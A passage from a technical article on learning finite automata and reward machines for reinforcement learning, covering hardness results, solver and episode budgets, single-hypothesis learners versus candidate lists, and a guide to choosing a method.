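The problem remains hard even if we allow a few spare states. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth) showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest one's. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened this result, ruling out a guarantee within a factor of n^(1−ε) for data of size n. Since the prefix tree has at most about n states, a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement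 on it in the worst case. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) showed that the problem is also NP-complete when the data is one long episode with a label after every step.

These are worst-case results. On random problems with twelve states, the incremental solver described earlier listed every minimal DFA in about a minute.

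### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Some published lower bounds for DFA consistency rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which two AI-generated algorithms refuted in October 2026. ETH held that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three literals per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Fernau, Heggernes and Villanger used ETH in *A Multivariate Analysis of Some DFA Problems* to argue that trying every transition table is close to the best possible method. With t states and m letters, there are t^(tm) tables, and under ETH no algorithm could reduce the exponent to a smaller order than tm. They derived a similar bound in terms of the number and length of the traces.

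Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a graph with three colours. The three states of the DFA stand for the colours, each vertex and each edge is a letter, and two-symbol traces force neighbouring vertices to lead to different states. On these instances the new algorithms are faster than the bound allowed, because each label constrains only a fixed number of true-or-false variables.

The gain is less clear for large automata. A transition table with n states over two letters takes about 2n log₂ n bits, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that, for some graph problems, the new bounds are not subexponential in n when the formula needs about n log n variables.

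A slightly weaker lower bound still holds under an older assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many ETH-based bounds carry over to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Under this hypothesis, three-colouring can't be solved in 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) time for any ε > 0. Combined with the reduction of Fernau and colleagues, this means no algorithm finds consistent three-state DFAs over m letters in 2^(O(m^(1−ε))) time, up to polynomial factors. The NP-completeness results and the theorem of Pitt and Warmuth don't depend on ETH.

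Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm changes nothing for solvers in use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version would overtake the best known methods for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, whereas the formula for a twelve-state DFA over two letters has 288 transition variables.

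### Where the budget goes

A learner spends time finding candidates, planning with each one, and running further episodes. In an experiment by Neider and colleagues on an office task, their single-machine learner took a median of 454,500 training steps and 149 seconds of solver time, with about six solver runs. In a simulator that performs 10,000 steps per second, the training would take 45 seconds, less than the solver. A physical robot that takes one step per second would need more than five days, and the solver would account for 0.03 percent of the total time.

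These figures also allow a rough comparison between keeping one candidate and keeping many. Suppose 20 equally likely candidates remain. Each solver run takes 24 seconds, as in the experiment. Training a policy in simulation takes 14 seconds, based on the 142,500 steps the same learner needed with a full outline of the task.

Suppose there are 20 candidates. A learner that commits to one follows it until an episode fails, then switches to another. If each failure rules out only the current candidate, the learner fails 9.5 times on average before it reaches the right one. A learner that keeps all 20 and can always split them as evenly as possible needs 4.4 episodes on average to identify the right one.

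| | One at a time | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | 256 s | 489 s |
| Planning | 150 s | 285 s |
| Further episodes | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Total if an episode takes 0.01 s | 7 min | 13 min |
| Total if an episode takes 10 min | 102 min | 57 min |

When episodes run quickly, finding the candidate automata takes the most time, and committing to one takes about half as long as keeping all 20. When episodes take ten minutes each, running them takes the most time, and keeping all 20 is faster. The two methods take equally long at about 72 seconds per episode.

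The result depends heavily on how much a failure reveals. If each failure also ruled out half of the other wrong candidates, the committed learner would fail only about three times and would be faster however long an episode takes. The calculation also assumes a separate plan for each candidate. Planning for all 20 jointly could take far more computation, because their state counts multiply.

### The case for one automaton

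People who keep a single automaton argue that later episodes will correct its errors. If it predicts a wrong reward, some episode will eventually expose the mistake, and a mistake that no possible episode could expose has no effect on the rewards. The learner therefore doesn't need to track alternatives until an episode contradicts its current automaton.

Xu and colleagues use this idea to infer reward machines and policies jointly. Whenever a trace contradicts the current machine, a solver finds a smallest machine that fits all the contradicting traces stored so far, and training continues.

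Training uses QRM, a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues that keeps separate action values for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. If the machine is correct, QRM converges to the best policy, as ordinary Q-learning would on pairs of position and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues later learned the machine from experience too, for environments the agent only partly observes.

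Neider and colleagues prove that their version, which also accepts advice, almost surely finds an optimal policy and a machine equivalent to the true one on every trace that can occur. They report that the method of Xu and colleagues also converges almost surely to an optimal policy. The guarantee depends on choosing the smallest machine that fits the stored traces. The true machine always fits them, so the learner never proposes a larger one and has only finitely many machines to try. The stored traces also prevent it from proposing a refuted machine again.

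The guarantee has several conditions:

- The rewards contain no noise.
- The robot's position and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.
- The robot keeps exploring, so that every possible sequence of events eventually occurs.
- Episodes are long enough to expose any difference. The required length is at least the number of positions times (n + 1)², where n is the number of states in the true machine. For 16 positions and four states, that is 400 steps.

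The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* relaxes the condition on noise and still keeps one hypothesis. That hypothesis only needs the correct average rewards, because two machines with the same averages have the same optimal policy. However, the learner must know a bound on the noise, and the range of one noisy reward must not lie inside the range of another. For example, if one event gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2, a predicted average of 0.5 fits both, although their true averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

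A single automaton can also be enough when the class of automata is very narrow. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, model the behaviour of AI agents by merging all prefix-tree states reached by the same event. This leaves one state per event plus a start state, so the data determine a single automaton. On twelve datasets, the automata had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build. For one of the datasets, about 700 traces should be enough to see every transition, if each appears in at least 1% of traces.

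These automata help predict an agent's next step and whether its run will fail. But Cho and colleagues note that the automata do not recover the process that generated the traces. An automaton that remembers only the last event can't represent "visit the charger exactly once", because it is in the same state after one visit as after two.

### Counterexamples that come late or never

A guarantee that a learner will find the right automaton in the limit doesn't bound the harm its errors cause before then. If the robot acts on candidate 1 but has to finish at the charger, as in candidate 2, it may drive on to the loading bay and fail. The trace of that failure corrects the hypothesis only after the damage is done. A learner that had also kept candidate 2 would have identified the trip as risky.

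Other mistakes produce no counterexample as long as the robot follows its policy. Suppose the real task is candidate 5, under which any visit counts, and each charge reduces the reward by 0.2. If the robot assumes candidate 1, it goes to the charger, succeeds and earns 0.8 every time. It could earn 1 by going to the loading bay instead, but nothing in its episodes contradicts candidate 1.

Random exploration would eventually reveal this, but it can take a long time. Suppose the loading bay is five steps off the usual route and the robot moves in one of four random directions on 5 percent of its steps. The chance that it takes five random steps in a row, all in the right direction, is about 3 in 10 billion.

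A machine can predict every reward correctly and still be of little use. In a simulated taxi task, the learner of Neider and colleagues inferred a two-state machine that gave a reward once the passenger was at the destination. This machine matched every possible trace, so no counterexample arose, but the taxi never reached the optimal reward. The taxi had no record of whether the passenger was aboard, which violates the condition that its position and action determine what can happen next. Advice that led the learner to add a third state for the pickup solved the problem. Keeping many candidates would not necessarily have helped, because a learner that discards equivalent machines would have dropped the three-state machine.

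Before a risky episode, a committed learner can guard against some of these errors by running its plan through the solver check described earlier. In the budget above, this would take about 24 seconds, much less than a wasted ten-minute episode.

### Choosing a method

The state counts below are rough guides for small alphabets. If several rows apply, the cost of an error should usually decide.

| Situation | What to keep | Why |
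|---|---|---|
| Up to about a dozen states, reliable labels, and a list short enough to finish | Full list | The votes are exact, and the solver can prove that no candidate of that size is missing |
| Reliable labels, but too many candidates to list | Posterior samples, with walks that start from different solver solutions | The samples reflect the chosen prior instead of the solver's search order |
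| Noisy labels or rewards | Posterior samples with a soft likelihood | One wrong label doesn't eliminate the right automaton |
| Dozens of states and thousands of traces | Ensemble, with its vote shares checked on held-out traces | State merging is fast where solvers and random walks are slow |
| Errors that are costly or impossible to undo | Full list that includes sizes above the minimum, or posterior samples plus a solver check of each plan | The danger may appear only under a larger or less probable automaton |
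| An operator who can answer questions | Full list, or two candidates at a time if the list is too long | Each answer to a distinguishing question removes at least one candidate |
| Cheap episodes, harmless errors and no noise | Single automaton, repaired after counterexamples | Mistakes cost less than keeping alternatives |
| One policy that is optimal under every remaining candidate | Single automaton | The remaining differences don't affect what the robot should do in this environment |
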